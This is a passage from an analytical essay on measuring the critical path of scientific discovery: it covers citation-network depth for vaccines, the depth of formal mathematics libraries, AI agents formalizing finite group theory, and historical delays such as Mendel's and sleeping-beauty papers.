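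They also advise against relying on any single path. Path lengths are counted in whole steps, so ties are common, and a program that reports one longest path has usually picked it from many by an arbitrary rule. They prefer to list every node with a criticality of zero.

Two methods can agree without either finding real dependencies, because both work from the same citations. Ho and colleagues mention a 2021 study by F. Filippin in which main path analysis failed to find the backbone of semiconductor manufacturing. They blame the method's reliance on a single path. Another possible explanation is that chip makers keep much of what they know out of patents, in which case listing more paths wouldn't help.

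### Eight vaccines

Order in Innovation is the most direct attempt to find the critical path of a discovery from its documents. Ho and colleagues chose vaccines because the law requires developers to register trials and seek approval, so the records are unusually good. They took two vaccines from each of four technologies: mRNA (the Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech vaccines), modified viruses (the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine and Janssen's Ebola vaccine Zabdeno), weakened viruses (a dengue vaccine and the smallpox vaccine Imvanex), and pieces of protein (the Novavax Covid vaccine and the shingles vaccine Shingrix).

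For each vaccine, the researchers began with the approval document and collected the papers, patents and clinical trials it mentioned. They added patents listed in the manufacturers' leaflets and websites, and searched for others using the drug names in the trial records. They then followed references back three steps from the approval and added any links between the documents already collected. Because these documents cite each other, the longest chains can have many more than three steps. But any work whose shortest route to the approval is more than three citations is missing, so the chains probably leave out the oldest work.

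The eight networks have 569,660 nodes in total, of which 439,417 are documents and the rest are grants and funders. Ho and his colleagues give a total of 4.38 million links, but their figures for the individual vaccines add up to 3.45 million.

The longest paths for the Moderna vaccine ran through work that specialists would expect. They included early attempts to make influenza vaccines from mRNA, fatty particles to deliver the mRNA, and chemical changes that made the body produce more of the target protein. Basic research on how cells modify RNA and how modified RNA could avoid triggering the immune system's sensors came earlier. The clinical trials and the approval came last. In the Pfizer/BioNTech network, the documents far from the longest paths were mostly clinical studies of how common other diseases were and who was at risk.

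To check the method, they looked for documents that experts had cited in three reviews of mRNA vaccines. On a scale from 0 to 1, these had a median criticality of 0.14 in the Pfizer/BioNTech network, compared with 0.50 for the other documents, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But reviews cite papers that are important and relevant, and a paper can be both without having delayed later work. Research on mRNA vaccines would probably lie closer to the longest paths than research on the prevalence of diabetes, even if several teams could have done all the vaccine research at the same time.

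One entry on the Moderna path, a trial in young children, can't have been a prerequisite because it began in 2021, after US regulators had authorised the vaccine for adults in December 2020. It was probably included because Ho and his colleagues pooled the references from three regulators' documents, some of which came later. This mistake is easy to spot because the dates are well known, but it would be much harder to find a paper that came early enough but wasn't needed.

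They also measured how long each step took, using Imvanex as an example. Among the early papers on its longest paths, each step took 50 to 1,300 days, while among the later papers it took about a year. For patents and trials, the time per step ranged from -300 to 300 days. Some values are negative because a patent keeps its original filing date even when people later add references to newer work. Ho and his colleagues suggest that innovation sped up as researchers became more numerous and more focused on the vaccine. But the citation data for early years are patchy, and if intermediate papers are missing, the remaining steps will look longer than they were.

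Their ranking of funders is less convincing. The US military research agency DARPA funded 38 documents in the Shingrix network, of which five (13%) counted as critical. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases funded 2,803, of which 67 (2.4%) counted as critical. DARPA's higher percentage rests on only five documents. The ranking also counted a document as critical if its criticality was below 35% of the network's height, a threshold the team chose because it put most funders on the critical path.

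The same group later used these networks to study who did what in developing the mRNA vaccine and how later stages of innovation feed back into earlier ones. For chain length, the most useful follow-up is by Price and Evans, who found that 201 of the 153,448 nodes in the Zabdeno network had a criticality of zero. Every node on a longest chain must be among these, so the chain has at most 201 steps.

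The Zabdeno network contains about 124,500 documents. If each took the same time to produce, total work would be at least 600 times the length of the longest chain, which gives a rough parallelism ratio. Thousands of laboratories were already working in parallel, so they had used up much of the large scope for parallel work that this ratio implies. Most of the documents were also surely unnecessary for the vaccine. If only 1% were needed and the longest chain stayed at 201 steps, the ratio would fall to about 6.

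### How depth should grow with the number of papers

Amodei's two views about speed-up require a graph that gets wider much faster than it gets deeper. The Price model predicts such a graph. Derek de Solla Price, the historian who imagined the blindfolded apple-pickers, devised it in the 1970s to explain why a few papers get so many citations. Papers join the network one at a time, and each cites m earlier ones. For each reference, with probability p, the author chooses an earlier paper with a chance proportional to the citations it already has, so popular papers become more popular. Otherwise, the author picks an earlier paper at random.

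Evans and colleagues calculated the length of a path that goes from each paper to its most recent reference, then to that paper's most recent reference, and so on back to the start. In a large network this is

length ≈ m(1 − p) ln t + constant

where t is the number of papers. Another path may be longer, so the formula gives a lower bound on the longest chain.

The logarithm comes from how far back each step goes. Suppose every paper has ten references, seven chosen by popularity and three at random, so that m(1 − p) = 3. Popular papers are mostly old, so the most recent reference is usually one of the three random ones. With papers numbered in order of publication, the most recent of three random choices is on average three-quarters of the way along the list. Each step back reduces the logarithm of the paper's number by an average of 1/3, so a path from paper t takes about 3 ln t steps to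 reach the beginning.

Going from a million papers to 100 million then adds 3 × ln 100, or about 14 steps. In simulations of up to 100 million papers, Evans and his colleagues found that the longest path also grew with the logarithm of the number of papers, but with a larger coefficient, so it would gain more than 14 steps. Even so, a hundredfold increase in the literature would add little depth.

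If 70% of the references were never really used, the increase in the lower bound depends on which ones. If the unused references are the seven popular ones, the coefficient stays at 3 and the lower bound still rises by 14 steps. If they are a random selection, each paper keeps about three references, of which only 0.9 are random choices, and the lower bound rises by about four steps.

The slow growth follows from an unrealistic assumption, so it isn't good evidence for Amodei. In the model, the most recent reference in paper number 100 million would on average be to roughly paper number 75 million. If the literature grows by 5% a year, that paper is six years old. Real authors strongly prefer recent work and can usually find something from the past year or two to cite. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out this preference.

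This preference could make chains grow much faster. If each paper cites at least one from the year before, the longest chain gains a link every year. If the literature grows 5% a year, it takes about 94 years to go from a million papers to 100 million, so the chain would gain about 94 links.

Chains also get longer as the artificial networks of Price and Evans grow. They scattered points over a square and linked each one only to nearby points above it and to its right, much as authors cite related and fairly recent work. The longest path had about 136 links with 5,000 points, 438 with 50,000 and 622 with 100,000. Its length grows roughly with the square root of the number of points, so a network 100 times as large would have a longest path about ten times as long.

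The choice of null model therefore affects how a long chain should be interpreted. If a real citation network has a longer chain than the Price model predicts, its science may have been unusually sequential, or researchers may just have preferred to cite recent papers. A better null model would keep the real age of each reference and randomize which paper of that age it cites.

### What a citation step stands for

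Some of the measured depth comes from the way scientists publish. A laboratory that writes one paper a year and always cites its last one creates a ten-step chain in a decade, even if its ten projects were unrelated. If it splits each project into three papers, the chain has 30 steps. Faster publication also lengthens chains, because authors can cite more recent work. Ho and colleagues count every link equally, on the grounds that peer review sets a minimum amount of novelty for each document and that researchers publish as soon as they reach it. Even if that is true, a document can be novel enough to publish without containing a result that other researchers needed before they could do their own work.

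The pace of about one year per step among the later Imvanex papers fits this explanation, but it also fits a series of one-year experiments that each needed the previous result. The dates alone are not enough to tell which is right.

Treating the longest citation path as a critical path, as Ho and colleagues do, has a more basic problem. Kelley and Walker had an estimated duration for each job. In a citation network, the only durations are the gaps between dates, and these add up to the same total along every chain between the same two documents. If one chain of five documents and another of 25 both connect a 1990 paper to a 2020 approval, both span 30 years. The dates can't show which chain delayed the vaccine, and the chain of 25 may simply belong to a field where people publish more often.

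Finding the real critical path would require knowing how long each piece of work took and whether it could have started earlier, which citations don't record.

False links also distort chain length more than most other statistics. If each link independently had a 90% chance of being a real dependence, a given chain of 20 links would have only a 12% chance of being entirely real. If each link had a 30% chance, the chain's chance would be about one in 30 billion. A large network contains so many chains that some fairly long ones may well be real, but the longest is likely to include some links that are not real dependences.

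The method is still useful for deciding what to read. Nobody could check 124,500 documents by hand, but a few specialists could read the 201 on Zabdeno's longest paths and judge for each link whether the later team could have succeeded without the earlier result. In formal mathematics, software has already done much of that checking by certifying that each proof follows from the results it uses.

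## Measuring chain length in formal mathematics

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already checked. Mathematicians must write their proofs in a formal language, which is slow, but they get a complete list of the earlier results each proof uses. Nobody can add a result out of politeness or omit one by mistake, and removing any listed result would make the proof as written fail.

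No other field has dependency data this clean, though a certified link still shows only what one particular proof used.

*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean. Volunteers have been building Mathlib since 2017, and on 2 February 2026 it had 308,129 declarations (named theorems, definitions and similar items) in 7,563 files.

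### Three depths for one library

Li and colleagues drew three graphs of the same library. The nodes are files in the first graph, declarations in the second, and namespaces in the third. A namespace is a group of declarations whose names begin the same way.

| Nodes | Number of nodes | Number of links | Depth as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 7,563 | 23,570 | 153 |
| Declarations | 308,129 | 8,436,366 | 84 |
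| Namespaces | 10,097 | 332,081 | 8 |

The figure for files counts links, while the one for declarations counts layers, so the longest chains have 154 files and 84 declarations.

The graph of files is deeper than the graph of declarations, even though smaller steps usually make chains longer, because an author who needs one theorem has to import the whole file that contains it. Suppose file B imports file A for a fact about primes, and also contains an unrelated lemma about lists. File C imports B only for the lemma. The files form a chain of three, but no chain of declarations is longer than two. This must happen constantly in Mathlib, because the typical import uses only 1.6% of what the imported file contains.

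The longest chain of files starts at a theorem about prime numbers and goes through measure theory, topology and logic to a linter, a small program that checks whether code follows the library's rules. Number theory doesn't depend on a linter, so not every link in the chain is a mathematical dependency.

Li and colleagues' better explanation for this depth is that importing whole files creates layers artificially. They also conclude that the layers reflect "genuine logical necessity", because transitive reduction removed 17.5% of the links between files but left the layers almost unchanged. But transitive reduction never changes a graph's depth, so this result doesn't show whether the links in the longest chain are necessary.

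The depth of 8 for namespaces is even less informative. The namespace graph has loops, because a theorem about natural numbers may use one about integers while another does the reverse. A single group contains 58% of the namespaces, and each namespace in it depends, directly or indirectly, on all the others. Measuring the longest chain requires merging each such group into one node, which leaves out every chain inside the group.

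That leaves the declarations, whose depth of 84 comes closest to a chain of mathematical results. But Lean's compiler inserts 74.2% of the links in this graph automatically. When a mathematician writes a + 0 = a, the compiler adds references to the definitions of "+" and "0" for this kind of number. Mathematicians proved theorems for centuries without writing down the two declarations that have the most incoming links, which are a device for reading numerals (almost 90,000 links) and the fact that everything equals itself (69,580).

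Li and colleagues also estimate how much faster computers could compile the library by working on many files at once. They report a critical path of 161 files and a parallelism ratio of 22.4, which they present as 7,563/161, but that division gives 47. Their definition of the critical path weights each file by its compile time, and 22.4 would be correct if files on the path took 2.1 times as long to compile as the average file. However, the printed calculation doesn't include compile times. The 161 is also doubtful, because a graph with 154 layers can't contain a path of 161 files. It may come from another version of the import graph, with 47,201 links, that they list elsewhere.

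Counting declarations instead of files gives a ratio of about 3,700, so the choice of node affects the ratio even more than it affects the depth.

### How deep is 2 + 2 = 4?

Metamath is another proof assistant, with a library that builds mathematics from the axioms of logic and set theory. Its proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is only a few lines long. But Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999) explains that the 2 and the 4 are complex numbers, so the proof depends on the library's whole construction of the complex numbers.

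Published figures for the depth of this theorem differ. In *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, the forum user Anarcocap-socdem (2024) noticed that Metamath's website put it 184 layers above the axioms, while the Metamath program reported a maximum path length of 84. (Mathlib's depth is also 84, by coincidence.) The user wondered whether one figure was a typo. Somebody may instead have found shorter proofs after the website's figure was written.

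The library has a second proof that uses only the whole numbers, built directly from sets, and it needs fewer intermediate steps. Even this proof uses more set theory than adding small numbers requires. Norman Megill, who created Metamath, showed how to list the proof's axioms in Megill (2021), *Is there a proof for "2+2=4" without passing through the reals?*. There are 22, including one which guarantees that the subsets of any set, even an infinite one, form a set. The program can list the axioms a proof used, but it can't determine which axioms the theorem needs.

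### What the layers are for

Anarcocap-socdem also reported that the complex-number proof uses 619 other theorems, with 12,178 steps in total. If every theorem were replaced by its own proof each time it appeared, the proof would have about 5.9 trillion steps. Reusing theorems shortens the proof by a factor of about 480 million.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, measured this saving across Mathlib. For each entry, they calculated how many basic symbols it would contain if somebody expanded every reference. If entry u refers w₁ times to entry v₁, w₂ times to v₂, and so on, then

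length(u) = w₁ × length(v₁) + w₂ × length(v₂) + …

If each entry refers twice to the one below it, replacing every reference with the full text it refers to doubles the length with each layer, so one symbol at the bottom becomes 1,024 after ten layers. In Mathlib, the median expanded length also roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest entry expands to about 10^104 symbols. But the text that authors write stays about the same length at every depth, with a median of roughly 50 to 120 words and symbols per entry.

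To explain the pattern, Aksenov and colleagues compare mathematics with two simple systems of strings. In the first, the order of symbols doesn't matter, so a string is just a count of each symbol, and names for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on make descriptions of enormous strings short. In the second, order matters, and there are so many possible strings that even a much larger supply of names shortens a typical one only by a constant factor. Because Mathlib's figures fit the first system, the team infers that humans work in a small region of all possible mathematics, where good definitions save a great deal of writing.

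Some of the depth that limits speed-up exists because mathematicians keep each step short. They could remove ten layers by writing out every reference in full, but the result would be about 1,000 times longer. Extra workers can't reduce the depth by brute force, and a real shortcut requires a different proof.

Because the written length of proofs hardly changes with depth, the steps are also more uniform in size than those in a citation network. They may still differ in how long they took to discover, since even a short proof can take years to find.

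Aksenov and colleagues found a maximum depth of about 300 in Mathlib, while Li and colleagues found 84. Growth of the library can't explain the gap, because Aksenov and colleagues used an earlier version, dated October 2025. They counted 463,661 entries, 50% more than Li and colleagues, including some that Lean generates internally. Such entries could account for much of the gap by splitting one human step into several. Two teams can therefore get depths for the same library that differ by a factor of more than three, even when software has certified every link.

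### Logical order and historical order

The theorem at the top of Mathlib's longest chain of files is about primes in arithmetic progressions such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved it in 1837, but the chain beneath it passes through measure theory, which dates from around 1900, so he can't have followed that chain. Similarly, people knew that 2 + 2 = 4 for thousands of years before anyone constructed the complex numbers.

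Contributors order libraries this way because they want general foundations that many later theorems can share. They also keep revising the libraries. When Metamath's contributors shorten a proof, they usually keep the old version for a year and then delete it, according to Metamath Proof Explorer's *Most Recent Proofs* (2021). The library therefore loses the longer proof, which may have been how people first proved the theorem.

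A theorem's apparent prerequisite can also turn out to be unnecessary long after the theorem's discovery. The prime number theorem describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896, using the theory of complex functions, which mathematicians had spent much of the century developing. In 1921 the number theorist G. H. Hardy thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would find a proof without that theory. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found one in 1949, showing that the theorem does not logically require complex functions, even though every known proof had used them for 53 years.

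The 1949 proof rests on less theory, but its argument is intricate. In 1980 Donald Newman shortened the complex-function proof to a few pages. A team led by Jeremy Avigad checked Selberg's version of the 1949 proof in 2004 with the proof assistant Isabelle, whose library then had little complex analysis. John Harrison later checked Newman's proof with another proof assistant, HOL Light. The measured depth of the prime number theorem would therefore depend on which library a researcher used.

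Li and colleagues found that 43.9% of the links between declarations come only from proofs. A new proof of the same statement could remove any one of these links. The other 56.1% appear in the statements themselves, so removing one would mean stating the theorem differently.

The graphs also omit what mathematicians needed to discover a theorem but not to prove it, such as the motivating ideas, counterexamples and analogies between fields that Li and colleagues mention. Mathematicians might never have looked for a theorem if somebody hadn't first noticed a numerical pattern, but that pattern does not appear in the finished proof. Logical depth can therefore underestimate, as well as overestimate, how many discoveries had to come one after another.

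Li and colleagues suggest tracking the critical path from one release of Mathlib to the next. This would show whether the library is getting wider faster than it gets deeper, which is how science must grow if Amodei's two views about speed-up are right. The evidence would be indirect, since most of what contributors add to Mathlib is mathematics discovered decades ago.

### How fast AI agents moved along a known chain

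Mathematics is a good place to see how quickly AI can work through a long chain, because no step has to wait for cells to grow or for somebody to build a telescope. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to translate books and papers about finite groups into Lean and to write complete proofs. It worked on the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the original proof, which is scattered over hundreds of publications.

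In about seven months, the agents wrote more than 994,000 lines of Lean. They proved several large parts of the classification, including the Feit–Thompson odd order theorem and the Bender–Suzuki theorem. The longest chain beneath Bender–Suzuki has 458 links, not counting those in Mathlib, and the one beneath Feit–Thompson has 430.

Most of the graph is much shallower than this. Of the 30,298 declarations beneath Bender–Suzuki, half have a depth of two or less, and only 5% have a depth above 169. Each depth from 342 to 360 has exactly one declaration. This count alone proves that the 19 declarations form a single path, although Nie and colleagues say it doesn't. A declaration at depth 360 must use one at depth 359, and there is only one to use. The same is true at each level down to 342. So every longest chain beneath the theorem runs through all 19, and no team could prove two of them at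 once without changing the proof.

These 19 links seem to correspond to only seven numbered items in a textbook by Thomas Peterfalvi. An earlier team led by Georges Gonthier had proved the odd order theorem in the proof assistant Rocq using the same two main books. The agents' version has 15 times as many lines and, for one section of Peterfalvi's book, 80 times as many declarations. Much of the depth may therefore come from the agents splitting proofs into small lemmas.

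The two versions also took different routes. Gonthier's team used Puig's theorem, while the agents proved a theorem of George Glauberman's instead. The agents also used real analysis, which Gonthier's team had avoided completely. So neither Puig's theorem nor real analysis is a prerequisite for the odd order theorem, although a graph drawn from only one version would make one of them look essential.

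This project also shows how much the written record leaves out. People gave the agents three books to start from, and the agents followed references to another 12 sources, which supplied 65.6% of the pages they used. Some of the published statements were wrong. A theorem in one standard textbook had a divisor in the wrong place. The agents found counterexamples to it, and a person had to work out the correct version.

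Nie and colleagues tested parallel work on another theorem in the project, Glauberman's Z* theorem. They supplied correct translations of all the statements, so the agents had only to find the proofs. Proving the statements one at a time took 51.4 hours. Up to ten agents working at once took 12.3 hours, 4.2 times as fast, but processed 46% more text in total.

The longest task for a single agent took 7.6 hours. With the work divided that way, even unlimited agents could not have finished sooner, so the greatest possible speed-up was about 6.8. Counting declarations would suggest far more room for parallel work. For Bender–Suzuki, dividing the 30,298 declarations by the longest chain of 459 gives 66. The two figures come from different theorems, so the comparison isn't exact, but a few very slow steps can clearly make a count of declarations misleading.

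The longest run in the project lasted 9.17 days, and the agent had to condense the record of its earlier work 606 times to keep going. A run can include failed attempts, and a chain can pass through many runs, so the duration of the longest run is not the length of the critical path.

A rough calculation suggests that checking the chain took only a small part of the seven months. Rebuilding all the Lean code takes a little over half an hour, so doing it once for each of the 459 declarations in the longest chain would have taken about ten days. Most of the remaining time presumably went on finding proofs, failed attempts and repairs, which better agents could speed up. The way the system was organised also caused some of the waiting, because all the other agents had to stop whenever one repaired a mismatch between two sources.

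Gonthier's team took six years to formalize the proof of the odd order theorem in Rocq. The agents formalized that theorem and more about ten times as fast, but the comparison is tilted in their favor because they could start from Mathlib, whereas Gonthier's team had to develop much of its own library. The AI models may also have seen the Rocq proof in training.

More importantly, mathematicians had known all the main theorems for decades. The agents had to fill gaps and correct mistakes, but they didn't have to guess which theorems were true or worth proving, so their speed is at best an upper limit on how fast similar agents could discover such a chain themselves. A large number of new AI proofs wouldn't be enough to show fast movement along a chain either, because a hundred solutions to unrelated problems might only clear a backlog. The proofs would be evidence about serial speed only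 if some of them depended on others from the same month.

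## Separating necessary time from waiting: premature discoveries and slow uptake

Past chains of discovery usually took longer than they had to, because scientists sometimes left a usable result alone for years before anybody took the next step. For any chain,

elapsed time = time spent doing the steps + time in which a usable result lay unused

Only necessary time belongs in an estimate of the critical path. Dates alone don't separate it from waiting, because the split depends on when a result became usable. If a discovery can't lead to further advances without a second one, the years other people spend working toward the second are necessary time, even though the first goes unused throughout.

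### Mendel's 35 years

In 1865 Gregor Mendel, a monk in Moravia, reported that peas inherit traits through separate units, which biologists now call genes. His paper, published the next year, had little effect until 1900, when the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar results within months of each other.

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that the 35-year delay in recognizing Mendel's work was necessary time rather than waiting. In the 1860s nobody could connect Mendel's units to anything known about the body, and his statistics were foreign to biologists. By the end of the century, microscopists had discovered chromosomes and seen how cells divide them up, and statistics had become common in biology.

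How much of the 35 years was waiting depends on which of these later results a follow-up needed. Walther Flemming described ordinary cell division in 1882, and August Weismann explained in 1890 why the division that produces egg and sperm cells matters for heredity. Suppose that repeating Mendel's crosses takes four years and that nobody could usefully start before the last prerequisite was in place.

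| What a follow-up needed | Work (years) | Waiting (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Only Mendel's paper | 4 | 31 |
| Also Flemming's account of cell division (1882) | 21 | 14 |
| Also Weismann's account of egg and sperm cells (1890) | 29 | 6 |

There is a good case for the first row. The three botanists crossed plants, much as Mendel had, and biologists didn't connect his units firmly to chromosomes until 1902 and 1903. But three rediscoveries in one year suggest that something had changed recently, even if only that more people had become interested in heredity. The four years are also a guess, since Mendel's own experiments took about eight.

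Biologists may not have overlooked Mendel's paper. Eugene Garfield disputed in 1970 that they had, according to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025). If some botanists read Mendel and didn't see why his work mattered, a wider readership wouldn't have helped much.

### Avery, Polanyi and the problem of hindsight

Stent called a discovery premature if nobody could connect its implications to accepted knowledge by "a series of simple logical steps". His main example was a 1944 discovery by Oswald Avery and two colleagues. They showed that DNA from virulent pneumonia bacteria could give harmless ones the inherited ability to make a protective capsule, which implied that genes consist of DNA. Biologists discussed the result widely but, according to Stent, couldn't do much with it. At a 1950 symposium on half a century of genetics, only one of 20 essayists made more than a passing reference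 to the discovery, and he doubted that the DNA had been pure.

The obstacle was the tetranucleotide hypothesis, the belief that DNA repeats the same four chemical units in the same order. Such a repetitive molecule couldn't carry genetic information, so most geneticists assumed that genes were made of protein. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the four units occur in unequal proportions, which differ between species. Two years later, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA enters the cell and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Geneticists changed their minds within months, even though up to 20% of the protein could still have entered the cell and the experiment wasn't obviously cleaner than Avery's. This supports Stent's view that the missing link to accepted knowledge had held geneticists back more than any weakness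 in Avery's evidence.

In Stent's best-known case, perhaps only one or two of those eight years were idle. Chargaff later wrote that Avery's paper made him turn his laboratory over to DNA, so at least one scientist built on it at once. He measured the four units with paper chromatography, a technique that other chemists had published only in 1944. The missing concept therefore depended on a new technique, and the first six years look mostly like work.

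His other main case involves much more waiting. Between 1914 and 1916, Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. It assumed that gas molecules near a surface don't affect one another, which seemed ridiculous to physicists who had just learned how much of the structure of matter depends on electrical forces. A new theory of the forces between molecules made the assumption plausible in the 1930s, but chemists didn't rediscover Polanyi's theory until the 1950s. They lacked a necessary concept for only the first 15 years or so. The further delay of about 20 years was probably due to the theory's reputation as a crackpot idea.

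Critics object that people can call a discovery "premature" only in hindsight. *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (Hook 2002) collects responses to Stent from scientists, historians and philosophers. It starts from the question of why scientists reject some discoveries that they later accept as valid. People can ask this about a particular claim only once they know it was valid.

Stent thought people could apply his test for prematurity to current claims. His example was a series of reports that extracts from trained animals could transfer memories to untrained ones. If true, this would have been hugely important, but few neurophysiologists bothered to check, because nothing known about the brain suggested how such a transfer could work. Stent called the idea premature "whether true or false". Other laboratories had trouble repeating the experiments, and the idea has since faded.

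So his test identifies claims that don't connect to current knowledge, but it doesn't show which of them are discoveries. This hardly matters for dating past chains, since we already know which claims held up. It matters a lot for forecasting, because nobody knows how many of the claims scientists now ignore are true.

These cases show four causes of delay. Scientists may lack a concept that connects the result to what they know, lack an instrument or technique to follow it up, resist the result, or never read it. With the first two causes, somebody still has to do the missing work, so those years count toward the minimum time until someone finds a faster way to do it. Delay from resistance or neglect is only waiting. Several of these causes can delay the same result in turn, as happened with Polanyi's.

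### Sleeping beauties

Citation counts give a rough idea of how common long delays are. The physicist Anthony van Raan gave the name "sleeping beauty" to a paper that gets few citations for years and then suddenly gets many. His *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) described each case by the length of the sleep, its depth (at most one citation a year counts as deep) and the number of citations a year in the four years after it.

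Cases this extreme are rare. In van Raan's later study, *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), 989,205 physics papers had no citations in their first five years, and 52 of them, or one in 19,000, then averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. For medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the odds of a similar late rise at about one in 1,000. Much of the difference may come from the citation thresholds, which researchers choose more or less arbitrarily.

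Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, therefore devised a measure without thresholds, the beauty coefficient. Draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. The coefficient adds up how far the paper falls below that line each year, divided by that year's citations:

B = sum from t = 0 to t_m of [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t))

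Here c(t) is the number of citations at age t, t_m is the age at which the paper gets the most, and ℓ(t) is the height of the line. Dividing by c(t) means that early citations lower the score, and the max(1, c(t)) avoids dividing by zero. Take a paper that peaks at ten citations in its fifth year:

| Age | Citations | Line | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
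| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The total is B = 13. A paper whose citations rose steadily by two a year to the same peak would score zero. The awakening time is the age at which the paper's citations are furthest below the line, which is age 4 here.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers and found no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Scores ranged from slightly below zero to 11,600. The highest score went to a 1906 paper on adsorption by Herbert Freundlich, which became popular around 2002. They concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Garfield and Wolfgang Glänzel had concluded in 2004 that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. These findings are compatible, since most delays can be short even if they vary continuously.

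Burrell (2005) pointed out in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* that some awakenings could be luck, because citations arrive partly at random. This probably explains some mild cases. But when Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations between physics papers while keeping them in chronological order, the highest score was 30, compared with 1,722 for one real physics paper from 1951.

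The awakening time is more useful than B for estimating delays, because a high B can reflect a high citation peak after a fairly short wait. A paper with no citations before its peak has B = c(t_m) × (t_m − 1)/2, so one that peaks at 200 citations after ten years scores 900, while one that peaks at ten citations after 90 years scores 445.

Even the awakening time can badly mislead, because scientists can use an idea without citing the paper that introduced it. One of Ke and colleagues' main examples is Garfield's 1955 paper proposing a citation index for science, which was rarely cited for almost 50 years. But Garfield launched the index in the 1960s, and people had been using it ever since. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis has an awakening year of 2002, decades after the method became standard.

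Other papers were simply early. William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide in 1958, and its citations rose sharply around 2007, soon after physicists isolated graphene and chemists wanted to make it in bulk. Six of Ke and colleagues' top 15 papers are about surfaces, fine particles or emulsions, and citations to all six took off between 1997 and 2004, when nanotechnology was growing fast. In critical-path terms, these results had slack, because they were ready long before anybody needed them. It is hard to see what earlier readers would have done with them.

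*Storyteller* (2022) provides similar evidence by examining papers that cited both a sleeping beauty and the paper later associated with its awakening, before the awakening happened. These early citations drew some attention to the connection, but the burst of citations seemed to depend on innovative papers published at about the same time as the burst. If this holds generally, most sleeping beauties depended on new work for their awakening, and their long sleeps are poor evidence of wasted time.

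The case for neglect is strong, though, for papers that became widely cited only when a different field took them up. About 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Some of these later users probably could have used the result years earlier if they had known about it.

### From discovery to use

In medicine, researchers have measured the whole lag from a discovery to its use. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and three colleagues (2008) chose treatments claimed to be effective in at least one paper published between 1990 and 2004 and cited over 1,000 times, then traced their histories backward. The median time from a treatment's first description to its first highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years, according to passages quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The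 life cycle of translational research*. Counting from the first drug in the same class raised the median to 27 years.

The 24-year figure combines successes and failures. Treatments that later studies contradicted or found to be weaker had a median lag of 44 years, compared with 17 for the others. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for instance, had been available for decades before anyone claimed that they greatly improved survival. Because those claims were wrong, the decades before them weren't a delay in using a good treatment. The 17-year figure is better, though it counts from when somebody first made or isolated the substance, possibly long before anyone understood the disease.

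McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, tried to measure how long it takes to understand a drug's biological target. They counted the papers on the target of each new drug that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2014. For 102 of the 138 drugs, the count followed an S-shaped curve, in which rapid growth began at one point (initiation) and slowed at a later one (the established point). The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point and 36 years to approval. No drug was approved before research on its target reached the established point. Clinical trials and approval took about eight of the 36 years.

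This suggests that researchers were working for most of the lag. But the drug may have needed few of the papers they published, and the growing number of papers doesn't show whether more researchers could have shortened the 25 years. McNamee and colleagues caution that their data don't show that immature science makes drugs fail.

Drugs that entered trials before the established point took longer to reach approval, an average of 11.5 years compared with 8.5 for the rest. On these averages, a company that started more than three years early still finished sooner than one that waited for the established point. But the comparison leaves out every drug that failed, and early starters may have failed more often. For cancer drugs alone, *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) found an average of 44 years from initiation to first approval, including 14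 after the established point.

Newer estimates are shorter, mainly because they measure from a later starting point. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (2024) gives a median of five years from the first animal study of a treatment to the first human study, and ten to approval, counting only treatments that got that far. In 31% of the cases that reached a clinical study, the treatment was tested in people before any documented animal experiment, so even this part of the chain doesn't have a fixed order.

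Covid vaccines show how much of the time in the late stages was waiting. In *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (June 2020), Hanney, Wooding and colleagues asked how a process that supposedly takes 17 years could take 17 months. They had found earlier that promising treatments often wait for funding or ethics decisions. For Covid, money shortened these waits, teams ran animal studies and human trials at the same time, and companies began expensive steps before they knew the results of earlier ones. US regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

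Those 11 months don't include the earlier research that made the vaccines possible. The Oxford team had already been working on a vaccine for a related coronavirus, and the mRNA vaccines used a chemical change that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had published in 2005. The priority treatment is also hard to repeat, because one project can be given priority only if others wait. Many other laboratories were closed during the lockdowns, so competition for resources was much weaker than usual. Hanney and colleagues also think some delay is desirable, since regulators need time to learn whether a treatment is safe.

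### Which delays could AI remove?

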